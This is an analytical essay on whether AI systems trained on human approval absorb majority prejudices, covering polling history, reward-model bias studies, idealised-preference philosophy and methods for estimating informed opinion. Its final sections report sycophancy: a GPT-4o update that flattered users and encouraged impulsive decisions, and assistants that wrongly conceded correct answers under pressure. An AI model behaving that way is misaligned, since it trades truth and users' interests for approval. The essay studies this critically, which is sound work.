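Gallup's polls on interracial marriage show how much results depend on which question is asked. In January 1965, 48% of Americans approved of laws making marriage between Black and white people a crime and 46% disapproved, according to Gallup (2017). Three years later, 72% said they personally disapproved of marriages between whites and nonwhites. If personal disapproval was at least as common in 1965, then at least 18% of Americans both disapproved of such marriages and opposed punishing them. A developer who asked raters about the law would have found a nearly even split, not the large majority Gallup found when it asked about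 personal approval.

Raters instructed to choose the answer they agreed with would still have told the mother to stay away, and raters asked what their neighbours would think proper probably would have too. An instruction to help with any lawful request, whatever the rater thought of it, would have worked better for a couple asking which states would marry them. (In 1965, 19 states had laws against their marriage.) It would have done little for the mother, because she wanted advice rather than help carrying out a lawful request.

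The most effective instruction would probably have been to give the advice one would give if everyone in the story were of the same race. A rater following it would have had to ignore the one fact that made the wedding controversial. A more general rule to treat the races equally would have left more room for evasion. Virginia, for example, defended its ban on interracial marriage before the Supreme Court in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) partly by arguing that it punished the white and the Black spouse alike.

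So written instructions can override raters' prejudices, but only if someone at the company first recognises the prejudice. In 2022, OpenAI described a screening test that favoured raters who agreed with its researchers. If the researchers had shared the prejudice, a test like this would have removed the few raters who didn't.

A developer without that insight could still have noticed that other countries disagreed. In 1968, only 21% of people in Sweden, 23% in the Netherlands and 25% in France disapproved of marriages between whites and nonwhites. Such a gap doesn't prove who is right, but developers can use it to identify questions that deserve more than a quick rating.

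### Whom the public would spare in a crash

The Moral Machine, the survey about self-driving cars mentioned earlier, provides data on a preference that many people would call regressive. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) showed website visitors a car about to crash and two possible outcomes, each of which killed a different group of characters. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. In a session of 13 dilemmas, one was entirely random and two focused on each of six characteristics: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. The website also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve, whether any victims were passengers, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

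Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, so when the choice was between the two, the young survived about three times in four. Awad and colleagues also report a weaker but clear preference for sparing executives over homeless people, which is regressive if every human life has equal worth.

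It is less certain that most people prefer to save executives over homeless people. The respondents chose to visit the website, and Awad and colleagues acknowledge that they may not match the population of any country. An average also may not show how many people share a preference. Suppose 20% of visitors always save the executive and the other 80% ignore status. The executive then survives 60% of the time and the homeless person 40%, a gap of 20 points. Training on the pooled choices would teach the car to favour executives, even though most visitors have no such preference.

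Recruiting a wider mix of respondents might not help much. Nearly half a million visitors answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. Splitting them by any of these changed the strength of some preferences but never reversed one. Differences between countries were larger, and visitors from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. Awad and colleagues suggest that regular contact with inequality may affect people's moral preferences, or that egalitarian norms may influence both inequality and preferences. Either explanation fits the premise that raters judge by their society's values, although a correlation between countries can't confirm it.

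Germany had already taken a different approach in 2017, when its ethics commission on automated driving issued a list of rules. The ninth prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, and PBS summarises it as also covering gender and social status. A car following this rule could not favour the executive, however many people wanted it to. Awad and colleagues accept that public preferences should not necessarily be the primary guide to policy, but they warn that people may refuse to buy cars whose rules they find unacceptable.

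The same rule also forbids a car to favour a child over an 80-year-old, although visitors to the Moral Machine strongly wanted cars to do so. The commission rightly corrected another public error if equal worth rules out any comparison between victims, but it overrode a sound intuition if the child's death is worse because she loses more years of life. A written rule can stop a majority from imposing a prejudice, but the people who write it can be mistaken too.

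### Stereotypes and dialect in reward models

If training reproduces widespread prejudices, today's reward models should contain some. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models: 16 dedicated reward models and 11 chatbots trained directly on preferences, whose implicit scores they treated as reward scores. They then examined five leading reward models in detail.

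One of their tests, StereoSet, offers two ways to continue a short text. Both fit the context, but one repeats a stereotype and the other contradicts it. Converting the reported log-odds into percentages gives the following results for the five leading models:

| Subject of the stereotype | Number of pairs | How often a model scored the stereotype higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 52% to 67% |
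| Profession | 827 | 58% to 61% in four models, 48% in the fifth |
| Race | 976 | 33% to 50% |
| Religion | 78 | 33% to 46% |

The models favoured stereotypes about gender and, with one exception, about occupations, but mostly avoided those about race and religion. The result for religion is weak because there were few pairs, and only one model's preference was statistically distinguishable from chance. An overall score would have hidden this pattern. One leading model's leanings on different subjects nearly cancelled out, so it favoured the stereotype in 51% of all pairs, which looks neutral.

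Results from the wider group suggest that this is not just a chance result from five models. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the reverse. On race, seven leaned each way. The seven that avoided racial stereotypes were also the highest-ranked of the 13 models with scores on a standard benchmark.

One possible explanation is that developers correct the prejudices they recognise and leave the others in place, much as the moral-error argument predicts. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not set out to test this, and other results complicate it. On a second test, which changes only the gender of a pronoun, the five models leaned in different directions, and the model with the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet was almost perfectly balanced. A model's apparent prejudice therefore depends heavily on the test used.

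The scores also can't show whether a preference came from raters or from pre-training. Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not train chatbots with these reward models, so the effect on users is unknown.

Avoiding stereotypes can also lead a model to favor irrelevant text. One model scored an irrelevant sentence above a fitting but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, although the figure fell to about 13% when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation.

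Prejudice can also affect scores when language merely sounds wrong to a rater. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on matched texts in African American Language and in the English that white Americans more commonly use. The models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on the African American Language texts, and they frequently scored those texts lower. They also favoured replies in mainstream English when the user had written in African American Language. A shortage of training examples could cause the lower agreement even if no rater disliked the dialect, but people who write in it would get worse service in either case.

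Some moral biases in chatbots don't match the majority's views. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared chatbots' answers to moral dilemmas with those of Americans. Both favoured doing nothing over acting, but the chatbots did so more strongly. Most of the chatbots also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse with the wording. Such a chatbot might answer "no" both when a man asks whether he should report his colleague and when he asks whether he should keep quiet.

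Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and traced these biases to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can involve much more than ratings, so raters may not be responsible. But the result weakens the assumption that a trained model simply copies people's moral views. A model may exaggerate a human tendency or acquire one that few people have, and a developer who looked only for majority prejudices would miss both.

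### How a chatbot might slow moral change

Approval of interracial marriage rose from 4% to 94% even though newspapers, schools and films repeated the majority's views. Chatbots would have to hinder change more than those older institutions did to entrench the majority's errors.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes a way that chatbots could entrench a mistaken majority view. A chatbot learns its users' opinions and repeats them, and users take its answers as independent confirmation, without realising that they are counting the same evidence twice. They become more confident, the developer trains the next version on their more confident opinions, and the cycle repeats.

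Their mathematical model has a group of users who each make imperfect observations of some quantity and also consult one AI system, which learns from all of them. Trust is the weight that one party gives to another's belief, with 1 meaning as much weight as its own. Users and system end up confidently believing something false if:

number of users × the system's trust in each user × each user's trust in the system > 1

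With 100 users, trust slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough. Below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

This theorem concerns facts with one correct value. The users' own observations are right on average, and chance errors in the early ones decide which false belief the group adopts. The theorem therefore does not describe a prejudice that most people hold from the start, though such a loop might well strengthen one. It also assumes that users never notice the system is repeating their own views. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to give each person's opinion less weight as a group grows, so having many users does not guarantee lock-in.

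In one simulation, 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on four controversial subjects, such as population decline. Each repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had read all of their opinions. The group converged on a position near one end of the scale on all four subjects. But the simulated people were given an authority to trust and no new evidence from the world, which often changes real people's minds.

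Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the same process in WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and versions of ChatGPT. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas were in users' messages across about 740,000 conversations. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward after each of three model updates. Over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

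The team calls this early-stage evidence and is not certain why the drops occurred. People's messages are also an imperfect record of their beliefs. Users may have asked about fewer subjects because they had found particular tasks the new version did well, and a narrower range of subjects does not necessarily contain more moral errors. The study gives developers a reason to monitor users' opinions over time, but it does not establish that chatbots have locked in any value.

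### Training for moral change

*ProgressGym*, an earlier project with the same lead author, proposes that developers train AI to follow moral views as they develop, rather than fix it to the views of one period. To experiment with this, the team trained 18 language models, two for each century, on historical writing from 1221 to 2022, to stand in for the people of each time. The team summarises each model's values as 19 numbers, based on its answers to questions about moral dilemmas, principles and views of the world.

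An AI system then has to keep up with values as they change from century to century, predict the values of later centuries, and interact with simulated people whose views it can influence. The third task includes the feedback loop that could produce lock-in.

The team tried two general methods. One retrains the system on each century's ratings. The other extends the trend in past ratings and trains the system on the predicted result. Gallup's figures on interracial marriage show how such a prediction works. Approval rose from 4% in 1958 to 20% in 1968, so a straight line predicts 36% in 1978, which is what Gallup found. A developer using this method in 1968 could have prepared for a change that would take decades more to complete.

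The same line would have reached 100% in 2018, and other trends stop or reverse much earlier. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) report that American acceptance of same-sex marriage and relationships has flattened after more than two decades of growth and continues to decline among Republicans. A system that extended the earlier trend would now predict opinions that Americans don't hold.

No method was clearly best in the experiments. At anticipating later values, the best version of trend extension scored 29.5 with RLHF, compared with 23.3 for retraining alone. With direct preference optimization, retraining alone scored slightly higher, 31.7 to 31.3. The researchers call the results exploratory and far from conclusive, and acknowledge that their historical models can reflect real changes in values only to a limited extent. Almost all the text was in English, so the models could at best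 represent one part of the world.

A more basic difficulty is that the project treats later values as better when it measures progress. A system scores higher on the second and third tasks when its own values, or those of the simulated people it influences, resemble the values of later centuries. The researchers describe this as neutral because they don't decide in advance which direction counts as progress. But if a society had accepted slavery in one century after rejecting it in the one before, a system that anticipated the change would have earned a higher score. The method can help a developer predict where opinion is going, but the developer still needs some other reason to think it is going the right way.

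### Which majority is mistaken

Minorities often recognise an injustice first, but they can also be wrong, so protecting minority opinions doesn't reliably avoid the problem. A method that preserved the views of the 4% who approved of interracial marriage in 1958 would also have preserved those of the 6% who did not approve in 2021. People in the affected group don't all agree either. In 1965, nearly three in ten Black Southerners favoured laws making such marriages a crime.

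Interracial marriage is an easy example because almost everyone now judges it by the same standard, whereas Americans still disagree about same-sex marriage. In May 2026, 65% said the law should recognise same-sex marriages and 32% said it should not (Gallup, 2026). Support was 87% among Democrats and 37% among Republicans.

Someone who believes that all couples deserve equal treatment will call opposition to same-sex marriage regressive and see today's majority view as an improvement on earlier ones. Someone who judges by traditional religious teaching may think that the majority is mistaken and that chatbots are spreading its error. Both can use the same four-step argument as a reason to distrust raters who disagree with them, but the argument doesn't support either view of marriage.

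Suppose raters say, by 65 to 32, that a mother should attend her son's wedding to another man. With the same weak drift penalty as before, the trained chatbot would advise her to go about 97% of the time. Two people could accept that calculation and still disagree about whether training had removed a prejudice or spread one.

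## What enlightened values would be

A developer who suspects that raters are mistaken needs another standard to correct them by. Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that AI can't become ethical just by learning what people already choose, and that a written list of values can be mistaken too. As a middle course, many philosophers start from people's own values and ask what those values would become without faults such as ignorance, haste, favouritism or spite. They disagree about which faults to remove and whose values to start from.

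### Correcting mistakes of fact and reasoning

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfil his request without helping him. His request is a worse guide to what he wants than the choice he would make if he knew where the diamond was.

Ratings can rest on the same kind of error, such as the false belief that parents never change their minds. The forum post *Superintelligence 21* quotes Paul Christiano's proposal for "approval-directed" AI, which goes a small way towards correcting this. The system takes the action that an overseer would rate highest if he considered it at length, whereas ordinary RLHF predicts the ratings people actually give. However, the proposal doesn't require the overseer to be impartial.

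In *Utilitarianism*, Mill wanted to correct for inexperience. He held that the more valuable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If these competent judges disagree, the majority among them decides. Someone who has never heard an opera gets no say on whether opera is better than football. Mill was asking which pleasure is worth more to the person who has it, "apart from its moral attributes", so he did not propose that these judges settle moral questions. A developer who lets only experienced people rate certain answers would be extending his idea.

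In the twentieth century, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton applied similar tests to desires in general. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. A student who wants to be a lawyer because her father admired lawyers might lose the desire once she has pictured a lawyer's working day clearly enough. If she still has it, it is rational by Brandt's test, regardless of how it began.

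In Railton's version, a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, which would help him more.

Both accounts start from the person's own desires. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that if a person's good depends on her own motives, it is easier to see why she should care about it. A standard imposed from outside might mean nothing to her.

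### Correcting partiality and malice

A fully informed person can still favour herself. In 1952, Roderick Firth tried to remove this fault by defining right and wrong through the reactions of an ideal observer. An online summary from the Swiss university EPFL lists the observer's six traits: he knows every non-moral fact, can imagine everything vividly (Firth's word is "omnipercipient"), has no stake in the matter, is free of passion, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth left out moral facts because it would be circular to define right through an observer who already knew what was right. His definition depends on how a normal human being with these extraordinary powers would react, not on any actual person's values.

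Firth accepted that any plausible description of such an observer would partly describe God. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that it is then unclear how anyone could find out what the observer thinks, or why his reactions should bind human beings. Ben-Moshe draws on Adam Smith, who thought that people learn to see themselves through other people's eyes. They realise that actual onlookers are often ill-informed or have something to gain, so they imagine a fair and well-informed one, whom Smith called the impartial spectator.

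Ben-Moshe divides this process into two stages. The first produces a "societal" spectator, who corrects false information and selfishness but may keep the society's prejudices. Among slaveholders, for example, this spectator might be perfectly fair between slaveholders but still prejudiced against the people they enslave. The second produces a "universal" spectator, who considers everyone the action affects.

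The economist John Harsanyi started from everyone's preferences and excluded some of them. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he separated people's actual preferences from their informed ones. In an earlier essay, reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he also gave no weight to antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that people who wish others ill still belong to the moral community, except for the hostile part of their personality.

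Ng, another economist, goes further and argues that a social evaluation should ignore people's concern for others, whether malicious or kind, unless that concern affects their own happiness. On this view, neither a stranger's wish for a refugee to do well nor another stranger's wish for her to do badly should count in itself.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky combined several of these corrections in a proposal for a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person. He wanted it to start by finding out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. He called these wishes humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

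The first two conditions correct mistakes of fact and reasoning, as in the case of the diamond. The third takes into account who people wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says he is doing it to stop Steve from hurting others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to be free of his hatred one day. The extrapolation would leave out his wish to kill Steve because Fred would disown it. Under the fourth condition, the AI predicts how people would change through contact with one another, since few people form their values alone.

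The volition is "coherent" where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted to account for the strength and consistency of preferences rather than take a simple majority vote, so a strong, consistent preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing it about. Later in the same essay, he had second thoughts about building these weighting rules into the system's first version, since they might make that version too hard to replace.

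Extrapolation can go too far for the person to recognise the result. Yudkowsky calls the gap "distance". At a short distance, Fred would agree as soon as someone explained. At a medium distance, he would need years of education and argument first. At a long distance, he would find his own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible. Yudkowsky argues that people who help one another in everyday life should stay at a short distance, because they are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in others' lives for those people's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that.

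A chatbot that advises one person at a time is more like the friend than the superintelligence. By this standard, it could give the mother in 1958 reasons to attend her son's wedding, but it should not claim that deep down she has already agreed to go.

The essay doesn't explain how to calculate any of this. Yudkowsky wrote that the technical problem might be too hard and that some of the ideas might turn out to be ill-defined.

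### A majority that knows the facts

In an imaginary town of 1,000 people, 800 belong to one religion and 200 to another. The 800 want to keep the 200 out of the public swimming pool. They know the minority are no dirtier, noisier or more dangerous than anyone else. They have swum with members of the minority, have thought about the question for years, and still don't want them there. The pool's manager asks a chatbot whether to let in a family from the minority.

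| Account | What it corrects | Whose values remain | Does it condemn the exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill's competent judges | Inexperience | People who know both options | No |
| Brandt's and Railton's informed desires | Facts and reasoning | Each person's own | No |
| Firth's ideal observer | Facts, imagination, partiality, passion | A normal human being's | Probably |
| Ben-Moshe's universal spectator | Facts and partiality | Sentiments that people share | Yes |
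| Harsanyi's filtered preferences | Facts, reasoning, malice | Everyone's, without the hostile part | Yes, if the motive is hostility |
| Yudkowsky's CEV | Facts, reasoning, traits people disown | Everyone's | Not necessarily |

Mill's judges could report which kind of swimming is more pleasant, and in this town most of them would say segregated swimming. Mill would use his greatest happiness principle, which also counts the family's unhappiness, to decide whether the exclusion is right. Brandt's and Railton's tests are about what is good for each resident, and more information would change nothing because the 800 already have it. Railton's separate account of moral rightness could condemn the exclusion, but it does so by adding impartiality, since it counts the interests of everyone affected equally.

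Impartiality isn't always enough either. Suppose each of the 800 gains 0.1 units of satisfaction from the exclusion and each of the 200 loses 0.3. Adding these up gives:

800 × 0.1 − 200 × 0.3 = +20

Harsanyi argued that an impartial person would choose as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in the society, with that person's tastes and circumstances. She would then favour whatever gives the highest average satisfaction. In this town, excluding the family raises the average by 0.02, so she would keep them out.

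His ban on antisocial preferences reverses this, because it removes the majority's gain of 80 units and leaves only the minority's loss of 60. But if the 800 wanted shorter queues, their motive would be selfish without being malicious, so the 80 units would count again and the exclusion would pass. The verdict therefore depends on the majority's motive, and people who dislike their neighbours have every reason to claim that they just want shorter queues.

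Firth's observer has no stake in the swimming pool and can imagine exactly how it feels to be turned away, so he would probably object to the exclusion. Firth's definition doesn't guarantee this, because a normal person might have a general attachment to keeping religious communities apart, and the six traits may not remove it. Two ideal observers might then react differently.

Ben-Moshe's universal spectator gives a firmer answer, because the spectator must accept that nobody's interests and perspective are privileged over anyone else's. A member of the majority could object that this condition assumes what it was supposed to prove. Ben-Moshe acknowledges the general worry that such conditions tacitly include moral content, which would make the account circular. He replies that people can arrive at the conditions through ordinary experience of judging others and being judged.

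CEV's extrapolation removes the 800's hostility if they are ashamed of it, as Fred is of his hatred, but keeps it if they are content with it. Yudkowsky raises a similar case, in which 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and calls it "a real possibility". He considered ruling it out with a bill of rights but decided against it, because he expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three of them wrong.

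Instead he suggested that the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either let the system go ahead or stop it. He had doubts about this too. He wrote that an American of 1800 would have been horrified to see the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A Last Judge from 1800 might therefore have stopped the change of opinion that Gallup later recorded.

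So the accounts that reliably imply the exclusion is wrong are those that require equal concern for everyone or give no weight to hostility. Requiring knowledge alone is not enough. A developer who gives raters better information and more time can expect to weaken prejudices based on false beliefs, but has no reason to expect this to weaken a dislike that never depended on such beliefs.

### Comparing whole lives

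Full information may also be impossible to have. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. Suppose a young woman is choosing between life as a nun and life as a jazz singer. To be fully informed, she would have to experience each life, because descriptions aren't enough. But part of what it is like to be a nun who entered the convent at 18 is never having sung in a club, so if she samples the singer's life first, she can't experience the convent as that nun would.

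She might instead forget each life before trying the next, and then recover all her memories at once. Even then, she might not end up with a single point of view. The nun judges both lives by devotion and the singer judges them by freedom, and remembering both lives does not give her a way to choose between those standards. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind these accounts as a "birds-eye point of view" on our possible lives, and questions whether anyone could occupy it.

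Even if the woman could reach this point of view, she might no longer be the same person in any sense that matters to her. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations these accounts remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". He also reports Rosati's worry that the desires of such an idealised self would have no authority over the actual one. A shy man who loves his village could fairly ask why he should follow the wishes of someone who remembers a thousand other lives and is bored by village life.

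Railton's idea of a second self partly answers this. The idealised man considers what he would want for the shy man, not for himself, so he can find villages dull and still advise his ordinary self to stay in one. This only works if he still cares about the shy man's happiness, and someone with that much experience might have stopped caring.

A defender can also accept that some comparisons have no answer. Perhaps neither the convent nor the jazz club is better for the young woman. Full information would still show that she should avoid contaminated water in either place. Many questions people ask chatbots are more like whether to avoid contaminated water than whether to join the convent. The pool manager needs to know how the family would be affected and what the rules allow, and someone can tell him that without having experienced many different lives. But the developer must still decide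 which facts are relevant, and that choice can depend on values too.

Murphy himself rejects idealisation. He argues that the usual reasons for appealing to informed desires don't justify doing so, and that a person's welfare should be judged by what she actually desires. Fred's case fits this view because he already wants the diamond, so a helper can correct his belief about the boxes without asking what a better-informed Fred would want.

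This more modest approach would suit approval ratings. A developer could find out what a rater wants an answer to achieve, correct any mistake about which answer achieves it, and leave the aim alone. This avoids Sobel's and Rosati's objections because it keeps the actual person's aims, but it would also leave the town's hostility unchanged.

### Whose idea of enlightenment

Mill considered the objection that some people start out with a taste for noble things and become lazy and selfish as they age. He replied that they had lost the capacity for higher pleasures before they gave them up. This reply makes his claim that competent judges prefer the higher pleasures very hard to refute. If someone read poetry for twenty years and now prefers quiz shows, Mill can say she is no longer a competent judge. He also assumed that no educated person would consent to become ignorant. His judges' preferences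 may therefore show little more than what well-read people of his kind enjoyed.

Critics of "enlightened" values suspect that the same thing happens whenever somebody decides which preferences should count. Harsanyi, for example, wanted to leave out choices that people make rashly or in strong excitement. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, argues that the result is inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. Ng treats adding fluoride to water and prohibiting hard drugs as uncontroversial cases in which informed preferences or welfare should override what people actually prefer. But many well-informed people oppose drug prohibition, and some oppose fluoridation.

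Chatbot developers are open to the same suspicion. OpenAI screened its early raters for agreement with its researchers. If it had called those raters' scores enlightened, readers would have had trouble telling whether it meant that the raters were better informed or that they were more like the researchers.

To test for this, Yudkowsky imagines members of al-Qaeda programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanting to avoid a terrible mistake. He asks what advice he would give them that they would also want him to follow. He would reject "implement the Qur'an," and they would reject "write in my list of rights." Both sides might accept advice to correct their own errors and to include all of humanity.

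A developer could put each proposed correction through the same test. A secular developer and a religious one can probably agree that raters should know how a medicine works before judging advice about it. They are less likely to agree that raters would be wiser if they had read more moral philosophy or prayed more. Factual corrections pass most easily, but they leave the town's majority as hostile as before. Equal concern for everyone would protect the minority, but the majority is bound to dispute it. A developer who wants that protection has to defend equal concern openly as a moral commitment, and can't present it as what better information would have produced.

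Suspecting class bias in informed opinions doesn't prove them wrong. People who have studied a subject often know something that others would want to take into account. A developer needs to find out whether people disagree because of differences in knowledge or in social background.

### Estimating informed opinion from surveys

Political scientists have a statistical method for separating the two. Larry Bartels applied it to presidential votes in 1996, and Scott Althaus applied it to opinions on policy in 1998. The researcher starts with a survey that records each person's opinion, political knowledge and social characteristics, such as age, income, education and race. A model then estimates how opinion varies with knowledge among people with the same characteristics. The researcher sets everyone's knowledge to a high level, leaves everything else unchanged, and averages the opinions the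 model predicts.

Take a policy on which two groups differ:

| Group | Share of the public | Share who are informed | Support among the uninformed | Support among the informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | 25% | 30% | 40% |

Half of group X supports the policy at 40% and half at 60%, so its overall support is 50%. In group Y, three quarters support it at 30% and one quarter at 40%, which gives 32.5%. Actual support among the public is:

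0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 32.5% = 43%

If everyone held the opinions of the informed members of their own group, support would be:

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%

The method turns a minority position into a narrow majority. Asking only the informed would have given 55%, because group X makes up three quarters of the informed but only 60% of the public. The method partly answers the charge of class bias because it takes account of what informed people think without giving extra weight to groups with more informed members.

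The 52% depends on the strong causal assumption that uninformed people would think like the informed members of their own group if they learned the same things. This requires that, within each group, the informed and the uninformed don't differ in any other way that affects their opinion, and that holding the opinion didn't lead people to become informed.

The assumption can easily fail. The informed members of group X may be richer than the others, or more loyal to a party that favours the policy. Suppose knowledge causes only half of the difference in support between informed and uninformed people, and factors like these cause the rest. Teaching everybody would then raise support by 4.5 points instead of 9, to 47.5%, which is short of a majority. Support would reach half only if knowledge caused at least 78% of the difference.

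Bartels studied six American presidential elections, from 1972 to 1992. He estimated that the average voter's chance of choosing a given candidate was about 10 percentage points away from what it would have been with full information. Many of these errors cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost 2 points better, which could be enough to decide a close election.

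Althaus's estimates of informed opinion were more liberal than actual opinion on many social questions and more conservative on some questions about the economy and the size of government. He found no consistent shift towards one side of politics, which is evidence against the suspicion that "informed" is just another word for "liberal".

The measures of knowledge are open to criticism. Bartels used interviewers' impressions of how well informed each person seemed, which may partly reflect how fluently people spoke. Althaus used factual questions about politics, but people can answer these correctly without knowing anything about the policy in question, and a farmer who can't name the Speaker of the House may know a great deal about water rights. Estimates are also unreliable for groups with few informed members. If only a handful of poor young people in a survey score highly, the model estimates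 informed opinion among all poor young people from that handful, who may be unusual in other ways.

Random assignment avoids the main problem. If a researcher uses a lottery to decide who receives information, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average. Some of the deliberation experiments in the next section do this.

A developer could adapt the survey method to approval ratings by giving raters a short quiz on the facts behind each moral question and recording a few details about their backgrounds. On whether the sister should speak up, raters who know how such family quarrels usually end might give different advice from otherwise similar raters who don't. In the swimming pool case, the quiz would make no difference because all 800 members of the majority would pass it. The estimate of informed opinion would still be 80% for keeping the family out.

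## Immediate approval compared with considered judgement

The 800 people who want the swimming pool to themselves would give the same verdict however long they thought about it. But a person can also like an answer when she reads it and no longer stand by that judgement a month later.

For example, the woman whose parents have stopped inviting her gay brother to Sunday dinner dreads raising the subject. Answer B tells her to leave the guest list to her parents, and she is so relieved that she gives it a thumbs-up. Some weeks later, her brother tells her that her silence hurt him more than the missed dinners did. If she saw both answers again, she would now choose A.

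If 100 users in her position all react as she does, the developer records 100 approvals of B. Everyone gave the same verdict, so no majority has outvoted a minority and pooling loses nothing. Yet all 100 would reverse that verdict in a considered judgement, meaning one made after information, time and exposure to opposing reasons. A score can therefore fail to reflect enlightened values even when the raters all agree.

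A later verdict isn't necessarily better. She might turn against B only because things went badly. If she had spent the month learning nothing and talking to nobody, her second verdict would be no more considered than her first. A developer who wants considered judgements has to supply whatever the first verdict lacked, which in this case was the brother's side of the story.

The gap between immediate approval and considered judgement matters most when a model learns to exploit it through sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they like to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. Agreeing with a user isn't sycophantic in itself, since a user who says she did the right thing may be correct.

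### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were then using each week. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

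OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the update to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gives more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

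Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. On this account, the thumbs data were one cause among several. Neither explanation includes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

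Some invented numbers illustrate how an extra signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them at 0.2 and 0.9. If the user ratings carry 30% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.76 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Suppose also that the starting model gave each answer half the time, and that training used the weak drift penalty OpenAI reported in 2022. If training reached its optimum, raising the weight from 30% to 40% would increase the flattering answer's share of replies from about 3% to 88%.

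Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

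The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the fault. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The thumbs ratings had also helped to train the model, and a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will do well on a test that counts them.

Users can still recognise flattery, since OpenAI lists their feedback among the signals that exposed the problem within days. People may judge a model differently after a weekend of praise than after a single pleasant reply.

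Afterwards, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction is only a partial remedy, because a user could remain satisfied for years with advice that harmed her brother.

### How far raters favour agreement

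OpenAI's explanation fits an older finding. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants that newer models have since replaced. When a user doubted a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, the assistants often backed down. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

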